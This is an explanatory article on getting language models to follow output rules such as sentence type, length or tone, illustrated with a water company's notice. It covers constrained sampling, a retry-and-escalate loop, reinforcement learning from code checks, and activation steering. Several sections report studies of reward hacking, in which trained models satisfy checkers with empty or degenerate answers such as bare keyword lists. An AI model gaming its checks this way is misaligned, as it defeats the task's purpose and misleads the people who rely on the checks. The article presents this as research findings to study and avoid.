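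*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by checking all the possible next tokens at each step of a draft, so that one draft can rule out many openings, even if the draft is valid. The accepted texts provably still follow the model's distribution. In some tests, ordinary adaptive rejection still discarded more than 99% of drafts after 1,000 attempts, while the new method discarded 70–95% after 100. The water company would gain little from it, since resampling needs only 1.4 draws at $p = 0.7$. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide.

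No grammar can enforce "calm". A grammar defines which strings are allowed, but the same string can be calm in one situation and alarmist in another. "Supplies will fail in August" is a sober warning if the water company has forecast it and needlessly frightening if it hasn't. Software also can't judge calmness from an unfinished text. "The taps will run dry" can continue "is a rumour, and the reservoir is nearly full", so it would rarely be right to block the next token. In principle, a grammar could list every notice that would be calm in one particular situation, but someone would have to judge each notice first.

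A grammar can ban exclamation marks or words such as "squandering", but that is a narrower rule than one about tone. Even sentence type is hard to enforce this way. Blocking "Use" as a first word would prevent the imperative "Use less water", but also the declarative "Use of hosepipes has doubled since May".

### A procedure for the water company

For the water notice, the evidence supports a short loop that tries a narrow revision first and soon gives up on a draft that doesn't improve:

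1. Before the loop starts, block anything that code can rule out safely, such as exclamation marks, and insert the company's own figures.
2. Draw a notice at a temperature above zero and check every rule.
3. If the call fails or returns nothing, repeat it once without counting it as a violation.
4. If one or two sentences are at fault, quote them, name the rule and the correction, and ask for replacements only. Then check the whole notice again, because a change can break another rule.
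5. If most of the notice is at fault, or the revision repeats the same text or fault, start a fresh draft without the earlier dialogue.
6. After three fresh drafts with one revision each, stop and use an approved notice or pass the case to a person.

It is worth allowing more revisions than this for an exact word limit. On the length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 5% to 96% over the first four revisions, and several weaker models were still improving after the fourth.

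Why stop after three drafts? Suppose 95% of requests are routine, with a 70% chance that each draft passes, and 5% are hard, with a 5% chance. After three failed drafts, the probability that the request is a hard one is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95^3}{0.05 \times 0.95^3 + 0.95 \times 0.30^3} \approx 0.63.$$

If retries keep failing, the problem is more likely to be the request than bad luck, and further retries let the most violations through on hard requests. Somebody should check whether the prompt's rules conflict. For example, a model can't announce a legally binding ban without telling people what to do, however many drafts it writes.

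Some notices should go straight to a person, before the retries run out. These include notices on which the judge's verdict is "unclear", and any that state a legal duty or a health risk, since a mistake there could do far more harm than a clumsy phrase. The person needs to see the request, the drafts and the reports to tell whether the model, the checker or the rule was at fault. If they can't respond in time, the company can print the approved notice, which may be duller than a new one but is safe to send.

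## Can training or steering make rules hold without checking?

Checking and retrying don't change the model, so the same faults can return in the next notice. A developer with access to the model's internals can also train or steer it. Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its predictions, so that it breaks a rule less often. Steering keeps the weights and changes the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it writes. A water company is unlikely to do either, but it has to choose among models that developers have trained to follow rules.

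### Rewarding whatever passes the checker

The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt that contains a rule.
2. Code checks each response and gives it a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. A training program adjusts the weights to make the responses that passed more probable and the others less probable.
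4. The process repeats with thousands of other prompts.

In a common version, the program compares each response with the others in its group. If response $i$ receives reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}.$$

If six of eight notices pass, each pass gets about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt because the results don't differ.

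This method needs many rules that code can check. IFEval (Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues, 2023) supplied 25 rule templates, such as length limits and required keywords, with a short program to check each one. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark of how well models follow such rules. Developers then began to train models on the same kinds of rules, and soon even some models with two billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval.

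*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests whether those models had learned to follow rules in general. It introduces IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new rules, including one that requires two declarative sentences for every interrogative one. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The team attributes this to overfitting, where models learn the familiar rules and not the general skill. Some of the gap must come from difficulty, since IFBench also includes rules such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. But another of the team's experiments supports overfitting. A model trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 did worse on limits between 1 and 20 than one trained on the lower range.

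Training on more varied rules helped. The team used IFEval's templates with wider ranges of numbers, added 29 new rules and put up to five or six rules in a prompt. The table shows the results for Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model assesses answers to general requests.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
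| Reward from code | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward from code and a preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with code alone raised compliance but made general answers much worse. In one case, the prompt set a problem about a flower shop's profit and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The model just repeated the keywords in bold. This is reward hacking, where a model earns the reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

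For the last row, the team added a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. A response that passed the code check received a bonus if the preference model rated it highly and a deduction if not. This restored most of the quality but kept only about a quarter of the gain on new rules.

Newer models do much better on IFBench. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. These scores measure only compliance, so a useless answer that follows the rule counts as a success.

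### How a model can obey the rule and spoil the notice

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three judge models rate how well recent models answered the requests in IFBench, without considering whether the answers followed the rules. Models that followed the rules more often tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which followed the rule but scored 2.

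The team then trained five small models or model versions with rewards computed by code. Average compliance rose from 27% to 45%, while the quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell by 1.3 points even where a model had followed the rule before training. One model had to explain relativistic speed and end every sentence with an emoji. After training, it wrote one vague sentence about the subject, followed by "Every sentence ends with an emoji."

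The instruction "Declarative sentences only" could go wrong in the same way. A model rewarded only by a parser could learn to write "This notice is about water. Every sentence is declarative." Both sentences pass, but the notice no longer includes the request to use less water.

One remedy is to give the reward some information about the answer. Yoon and colleagues added a small bonus based on $\ell$, the average log-probability per token that the original model gives to a response when it sees the request without the rule. A response that passes earns the bonus if

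$$\ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1,$$

where $\ell_0$ is the score of the original model's own attempt with the rule and $\ell_1$ is the score of its answer without the rule. Below this range, the response may have little to do with the request, so it earns no bonus. Above it, the response earns nothing at all, because a model can make a text highly predictable by repeating itself. When the team simply rewarded higher probability, one model's responses became more than three times as long and very repetitive.

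With the bonus, compliance rose to 35% and quality stayed at 4.6. Compliance rose less than half as much as it did with the plain reward, so some of the plain reward's gain probably came from worse answers.

Goldstein and colleagues instead made content part of the rules. Their prompts specify what each section of a document has to cover. A judge model checks those requirements, and code checks things like word counts, so an empty document in the right format gets almost no reward. Training on these prompts led to much less reward hacking than training on Pyatkin and colleagues' rules. For the water notice, the equivalent would be to reward a declarative notice only if it also recommends using less water and includes the company's figures.

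### Fewer prompts that retries can rescue

Training against a checker can also make a model's outputs less varied, so that retries help less. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models on mathematics, with code checking the final answers, and then drew 32 responses to each IFEval prompt. After training, the share of Qwen3-8B-Base's responses that followed the rules rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 tries fell by 9.8 points. Many prompts that had sometimes worked now worked every time or never. The pattern was the same for the other model and on IFBench.

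Suppose that in the water company's loop, every prompt has a 50% chance of producing a good notice on each try, so at least one of three tries succeeds 87.5% of the time. Suppose also that after training, 60% of prompts always work and the rest never do. The first try now succeeds more often, but three tries produce a good notice only 60% of the time.

Wei and colleagues also trained models to follow rules and tested them on mathematics. The models began to state an answer at once instead of working through the problem, and they solved fewer competition problems even with 32 tries. After training, Qwen3-8B-Base usually opened with the word "Answer". Before training, it gave the opening word it later preferred an average probability of only 1.9%. When the team made the trained models start with step-by-step wording, the models solved more problems again, so training had not erased their ability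 to solve them.

On mathematics problems that also set rules for the response, training on rules raised compliance from 25% to 43%, but the share of responses that were both correct and compliant rose only from 9.4% to 14.8%.

These results come from a single training run per setting and concern how one kind of training affects another kind of task. They don't show that a model trained on declarative sentences would write less varied notices. A developer could test that by generating many notices for each prompt before and after training and comparing how much they vary.

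### A penalty that may have backfired

A Socratic tutor seems a good candidate for this kind of training, since code can search its replies for the answer. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, first trained Qwen2.5-7B on 797 tutoring dialogues about science for Chinese primary-school children. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{cog}} + \beta R_{\text{eng}} - \gamma R_{\text{dir}}.$$

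The first term rewards replies that require more thought than the child's question did, and the second rewards features that tend to keep children asking questions, such as analogies. The third penalizes directness, measured as the share of a question's key scientific terms, such as "photosynthesis", that the tutor uses before the child does.

The test had 30 questions, and a model played the child. A conversation succeeded if the child expressed the right concept within four rounds and the tutor never used a key term. Leakage is the share of conversations in which the tutor used a key term.

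| Tutor | Success | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Socratic prompt only | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| After training on dialogues | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| After reinforcement learning without the penalty | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning with the penalty | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-plus, Socratic prompt and limits on terms | 40.0% | 6.7% |

Adding a training penalty for leaking key terms was followed by more leakage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for its hints, and worked against the reward for engaging language. The last tutor, which had no such penalty but had limits on key terms as it wrote its replies, leaked the least. The team concludes that constraining directness during generation is useful, but penalizing it in training is harmful.

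The evidence for this is weak. The two trained versions leaked in seven and four conversations, a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate search for good settings, every run with a similar or larger penalty and no more weight on engagement scored below zero on the team's combined measure, while the run in the table scored 0.32 with almost the same settings. Results may therefore vary a lot between runs. The constrained tutor was also a different model, so its low leakage may have had little to do with the constraint. It succeeded less often than the best trained tutor.

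The measure of leakage is also narrow. A tutor could explain that plants use light to make their food without using the word "photosynthesis", and the code would not flag it. Shao and colleagues would count that explanation as a collapse if it gave the answer away.

### Steering compared with asking

Activation steering tries to produce a behaviour without an instruction in the prompt. In the simplest method, a researcher runs the model on each of a set of questions twice, once with an added instruction such as "Answer in lowercase" and once without. The researcher records the activations at a chosen layer just before the model starts to answer, and averages them over the questions. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the average with the instruction and $\mathbf{b}$ the average without it, the difference gives a direction:

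$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}.$$

When the model later answers a new question without the instruction, the software adds $\lambda\mathbf{v}$ to the activation $\mathbf{h}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this method and several variants with five rules. They used 100 questions to find the directions and 200 others for the test. A response succeeded only if it followed the rule and gave a coherent, adequate answer. The table compares the best steering result with an ordinary instruction in the prompt, as percentages of responses.

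| Rule | Qwen3-8B: steered / prompted | Llama 3.1 8B: steered / prompted | Gemma 2 9B: steered / prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 89.5 / 97.5 | 82.5 / 90 | 89 / 88.5 |
| One sentence | 71 / 94 | 29 / 93 | 13 / 86 |
| No commas | 31 / 95 | 33 / 91 | 63.5 / 92.5 |
| End with a question | 15.5 / 94 | 3.5 / 89 | 6 / 89 |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 91.5 | 0 / 93.5 |

Steering nearly matched prompting at producing lowercase text but hardly worked at making answers end with a question. With no instruction or steering, Qwen already both answered adequately and ended with a question on 16% of the questions, and steering did not improve on that.

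Cai and colleagues chose each method's layer and strength using the same 200 questions they tested it on, so the steering figures are probably a little too high.

The rules probably differ because lowercase applies to every word, so a constant push in one direction suits it, while a final question requires the model to recognise when it has reached the end. "Declarative sentences only" is more like the lowercase rule because it applies throughout the text, but the benchmark doesn't include it.

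Qwen's activations did contain information about the instruction. In a set of 40 examples, 643 of its 1,152 attention heads (small components that move information between words) perfectly separated prompts with the question rule from prompts without it. Shifting the outputs of 48 such heads still didn't make the model end with questions. Detecting an instruction in part of a network is therefore poor evidence that changing that part will produce the behaviour.

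The comparison is slightly unfair to steering because the steered models never saw the rule. A developer could put the rule in the prompt and use steering to reinforce it, much as Balp-Straffon and colleagues did when system prompts conflicted with users' instructions. But there is little reason to use steering alone for a rule that the developer can write in the prompt.

### Which rules can training reach?

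Training is most promising for rules that can be checked reliably. Code can detect banned words almost perfectly and identify sentence type fairly well, so a developer could train a model on both, provided the reward also covers the content of the notice. "No commands" and "calm" are harder because checking them requires a judge model, and the trained model would learn the judge's errors.

Suppose 60% of a model's notices give only advice, 30% contain an order that the judge catches, and 10% contain an order that it misses. If training eliminated the failing notices and raised the probability of every passing notice in the same proportion, about 86% would give only advice and 14% would contain an order, down from 40%. But the same judge would pass every notice, including those that still contained orders.

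Training may also favour some texts that pass over others, as when "Answer" became the usual opening. If the judge is mainly sensitive to words such as "must" and "should", the model could learn to replace "Households should use less water" with "We order every household to use less water".

Judges can still be useful in training when the criteria are specific. Goldstein and colleagues used a judge that agreed only moderately with people ($F_1$ = 0.73), yet its rewards for content reduced reward hacking. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), training on about 900 examples with expert-written criteria raised the share of criteria that a small Qwen model met from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as a model 60 times its size without this training. But success with detailed criteria doesn't show that a judge can reliably reward calmness or the absence of orders.

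A developer who trains on tone should break "calm" into narrower questions, such as whether the notice exaggerates the company's forecast, and test the result with people and a different judge. *ComplexIF* found that switching judges changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points, so a gain of that size under the training judge alone may not be an improvement for readers.
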